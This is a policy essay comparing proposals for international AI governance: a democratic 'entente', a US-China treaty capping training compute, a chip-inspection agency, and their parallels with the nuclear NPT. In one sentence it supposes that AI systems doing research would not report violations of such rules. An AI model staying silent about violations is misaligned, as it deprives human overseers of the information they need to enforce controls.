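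Dario Amodei had offered a more hopeful plan in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He proposed that democracies form an "entente" to secure the chip supply chain, build powerful AI quickly, and keep chips and chipmaking machines from their adversaries. The coalition would use its lead to gain military superiority, but would also share the benefits of AI with countries that supported it. He hoped its adversaries would eventually decide they were better off accepting the same offer than competing.

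This proposal is a sketch, with no inspectors or membership rules. Amodei also didn't say who would decide which members got access to the models. That mattered in June 2026, when the Commerce Department cut allies off from his company's models without asking them.

### A treaty that includes China

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) think AI much smarter than humans could cause human extinction. They want governments to stop anyone from building it until researchers know how to make it safe, which could take decades. No allied bloc could do this alone, so their draft treaty puts the United States and China on an executive council where each has a veto.

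The treaty would ban training runs of more than 10^24 calculations. Developers used more than that to train some well-known models, such as DeepSeek-V3. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs would need no permission.

Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100 chips would have to keep their chips in a declared facility. Sixteen H100s running at top speed would take about a week to perform 10^22 calculations and about two years to perform 10^24, so small hidden clusters would have little use. Members would have 120 days to find and register their larger clusters. They would not sell AI chips to countries outside the treaty, and would respond to violations with sanctions or, if those failed, by disrupting the violator's AI projects.

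The treaty would do less to stop criminals from misusing existing models. By mid-2025 developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 calculations, and had published the weights of many of them. The treaty would limit further training of these models, but people could still use them. Its main benefit against misuse would be to prevent the development of much better hacking models.

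Allies would also have little say at first. The Netherlands and Japan would have to restrict their toolmakers as Washington and Beijing decided, though Washington and Beijing could invite the two countries to discussions or later add them to the council. Scher and colleagues admit that the treaty would give up America's lead in AI and that governments aren't yet willing to sign it.

| | Belfield | Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang | Amodei | Scher and colleagues |
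|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it controls | Large training runs and advanced chips | Chips, weights and bids for dominance | Chips and chipmaking machines | Training runs, chips and some AI research |
| Who joins | The United States and allied democracies | No formal membership | Democracies, then their supporters | The United States and China, then as many others as possible |
| Who inspects | An international agency | Each state for itself | Not specified | American and Chinese inspectors and a joint technical body |
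| What members gain | New chips and use of joint models | Less risk of attack and terrorism | A share of AI's benefits | Supervised use of chips and existing AI |
| What happens to a violator | It gets no new chips | Rivals sabotage its projects | Not specified | Sanctions, then disruption of its projects |

### The nuclear bargain

Under the NPT, which took effect in 1970, most countries promised not to acquire nuclear weapons and to let the IAEA inspect their nuclear sites. In return they could use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes. The five recognised nuclear powers promised to work towards disarmament. Belfield's chip agreement copies the NPT's rule that members may export nuclear material only for use under IAEA inspection, which makes it hard for a country that refuses inspectors to buy fuel.

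The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has worked fairly well. It has 191 parties, and the IAEA monitors their sites with more than 1,400 cameras. But India, Pakistan and Israel never joined and built nuclear weapons, and North Korea joined, left and built them too. The inspections also took a long time to develop. The IAEA was founded in 1957, but governments didn't settle on its model inspection agreement until the early 1970s. An AI agreement may have less time, because open-weight models have recently followed the best closed ones within months.

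The main weakness of the comparison is that a stolen model, unlike a stolen kilogram of uranium, can be copied and run on any number of machines. Belfield replies that training a frontier model requires enormous data centres, which inspectors can find. This is a good answer as long as training needs so much computing power.

Dangerous AI may not need large amounts of computing power for long. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computing power needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 calculations to train today would take about 1.2 × 10^22 in four years, and soon afterwards developers could train it without telling any inspector. Scher and colleagues therefore also want to restrict research, which is much harder to police than data centres.

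In his 2026 study of how to enforce such restrictions, Scher lists 28 methods, from inspecting training code to rewarding whistleblowers, and admits that some are not ready. One precedent for rewarding whistleblowers is the US financial regulator's scheme, which gives informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion. But AI systems may soon do much of the research themselves, and neither conscience nor a reward would lead them to report violations.

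Civil and military uses also overlap more in AI than in nuclear technology. Most nuclear power stations use uranium enriched to between 3% and 5%, while weapons usually need about 90%, a difference inspectors can measure. No similar measurement shows whether a model is fixing a network or attacking it. Inspectors might be able to tell training from ordinary use, because training needs much faster connections between chips. But a gang using a finished model to break into hospital networks would look like any other user. Scher and colleagues would also allow lighter inspection of sensitive military data centres, which a rival government would most want to see.

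Private companies hold most of the technology, and they would have to admit the inspectors. Nuclear companies already do this, and the US nuclear regulator keeps two inspectors at every commercial power station. But companies worry about trade secrets. In the 1990s the American drug industry lobbied against an inspection system for the treaty on biological weapons, which still has none.

Companies also protect model weights poorly. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no AI company had reached the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND, the level likely to stop criminal syndicates. Stopping a hostile state would require the fourth or fifth level. That could mean intrusive vetting, windowless offices and a ban on personal devices, which would make it harder to recruit researchers.

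### What leadership would require of the United States

Any lasting arrangement needs an agreed list of the capabilities that members want to control. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, governments said they would try to identify capabilities that could pose severe risks, and Belfield wants to turn the results into common standards. But developers often learn what a model can do only after training it, when somebody may already have stolen it. Governments therefore use a threshold of computing power as a warning sign. Al Ramiah and colleagues would use broad tests of ability to adjust that threshold as training methods improve, because they doubt that tests for particular dangers can catch one nobody has thought of. Members would also need to revise the list faster than the Wassenaar Arrangement's consensus rule allows.

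Allies would also need to share information about threats. Belfield suggests that testing institutes tell one another when a company plans to start training a model, and exchange examples of dangerous answers. Sharing this information could expose it to spies. Klaus Fuchs, perhaps the most important Soviet spy in the American atomic bomb project, was a German refugee with British citizenship. But several of the other atomic spies were American, so excluding foreigners would not have kept the secret. The United States also already trusts the other Five Eyes countries with very sensitive intelligence.

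Allies probably care most about predictable access to models, and Amodei and Belfield both propose offering access as a reward. Allies have good reason to get the terms in writing. Britain and Canada gave research and scientists to the atomic bomb project, and after the war the United States denied them the bomb. Rasser's graduated measures would make a sudden shutdown less likely but wouldn't guarantee an ally anything.

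Belfield's stronger option is for a licensed organisation in each member country to hold a copy of the weights. The Commerce Department could then no longer switch off a French hospital's defences overnight by sending a letter. But every copy would be another target for thieves, and Washington would find it harder to withdraw a model that proved dangerous. A compromise might be to give copies only to a few allies whose security American officials had inspected.

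Park argues that Washington should also compensate allies for the sales they lose. None of the four designs sets aside money for this, and Belfield would instead ask allies to help pay for data centres that could cost hundreds of billions of dollars. But his joint project would promise in advance to buy the next generation of chips, which might bring allied manufacturers some new orders. Direct payments would be hard to get through Congress, because American toolmakers have lost Chinese customers too and would object to taxpayers helping their competitors.

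Finally, the United States would have to restrain its own sales. Belfield's chip agreement would bind the United States as well as its allies, so Nvidia could not sell large numbers of H200s to China unless China met the agency's standards. Scher and colleagues would also stop American companies from training larger models. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that cutting off China gives Huawei the Chinese market and pushes Chinese developers to build on Chinese chips. He may be right in the long run, but Huawei can't yet replace Nvidia, and the H200 sales make it harder to ask the Dutch to give up their own sales to China.

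### Whether a bloc would speed up an arms race

If a group of democracies withholds chips from China and tries to stay ahead of it in AI, China has a reason to hurry. Tegmark's *The AGI Entente Delusion* calls this entente strategy "fundamentally flawed" and against America's security interests. Scher and colleagues count Amodei's essay among the plans to "race ahead while slowing opponents". They reject such plans because nobody knows how to control a superintelligent system, so the winner would be in as much danger as the loser.

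Belfield replies that a clear lead makes a race less intense, because the leader has time to work on safety. That depends on the size of the lead. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A project with a six-month lead could not slow down for long. Tighter chip controls might widen the gap, but they would also make China more determined to close it.

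He has a better argument about surprise. A government that fears a sudden attack may strike first, and Washington could not easily plan such an attack in secret if it had to involve several allies and companies. A joint project would also produce records of its training runs and safety tests, and it could show China edited versions of them.

Belfield adds that his chip agreement would give China a way to earn access to advanced chips. But he expects the inspection agency to start without China, and it is hard to see how China could earn a certificate from an agency that its rivals control and that it can't join.

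The danger of a race comes mostly from the parts of these plans aimed at military superiority or at building the most powerful AI first. Allies could agree on a list of capabilities, share threat information and vet customers without pursuing either goal. China might welcome some of these measures, since it has agreed with Washington that criminals and terrorists should not get powerful models.

### Whether a bloc would entrench dependence

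Amodei's admirers and critics both expect his plan to concentrate power. Arena Magazine's *Life, Liberty, and Superintelligence* praises his essay and mentions "the long-term hegemony of Western democracies" as something AI might secure. Current Affairs, a left-wing American magazine, calls his division of the world into good democracies and bad autocracies "shockingly simplistic" and objects to strengthening the American military under its current president. Even allies who don't share the magazine's politics can see that the plan assumes the leading democracy will treat its partners well.

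Critics of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty have long said that it unfairly allows some states to have nuclear weapons and forbids others. Belfield accepts that his chip agreement would invite the same complaint from countries outside the inner circle, perhaps the United Arab Emirates or Saudi Arabia, which buy many chips but, when he wrote, had no effective rules for frontier AI.

He replies to allies that they have more power than they think, because the United States can't build advanced chips without them. If Washington shut them out, they could start their own project with Dutch machines, East Asian chip factories, British and Canadian researchers, and cheap electricity from Canada, France and Scandinavia. In 2024 the European Commission was reportedly considering proposals to spend €100 billion on AI research over five to seven years.

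Belfield considers this a distant second best, mainly because Japan, South Korea and Taiwan rely on the United States for defence. But allies might still use the possibility to negotiate better terms. They would have to do so before committing money and chips to an American project, because afterwards they would have much less to withhold.
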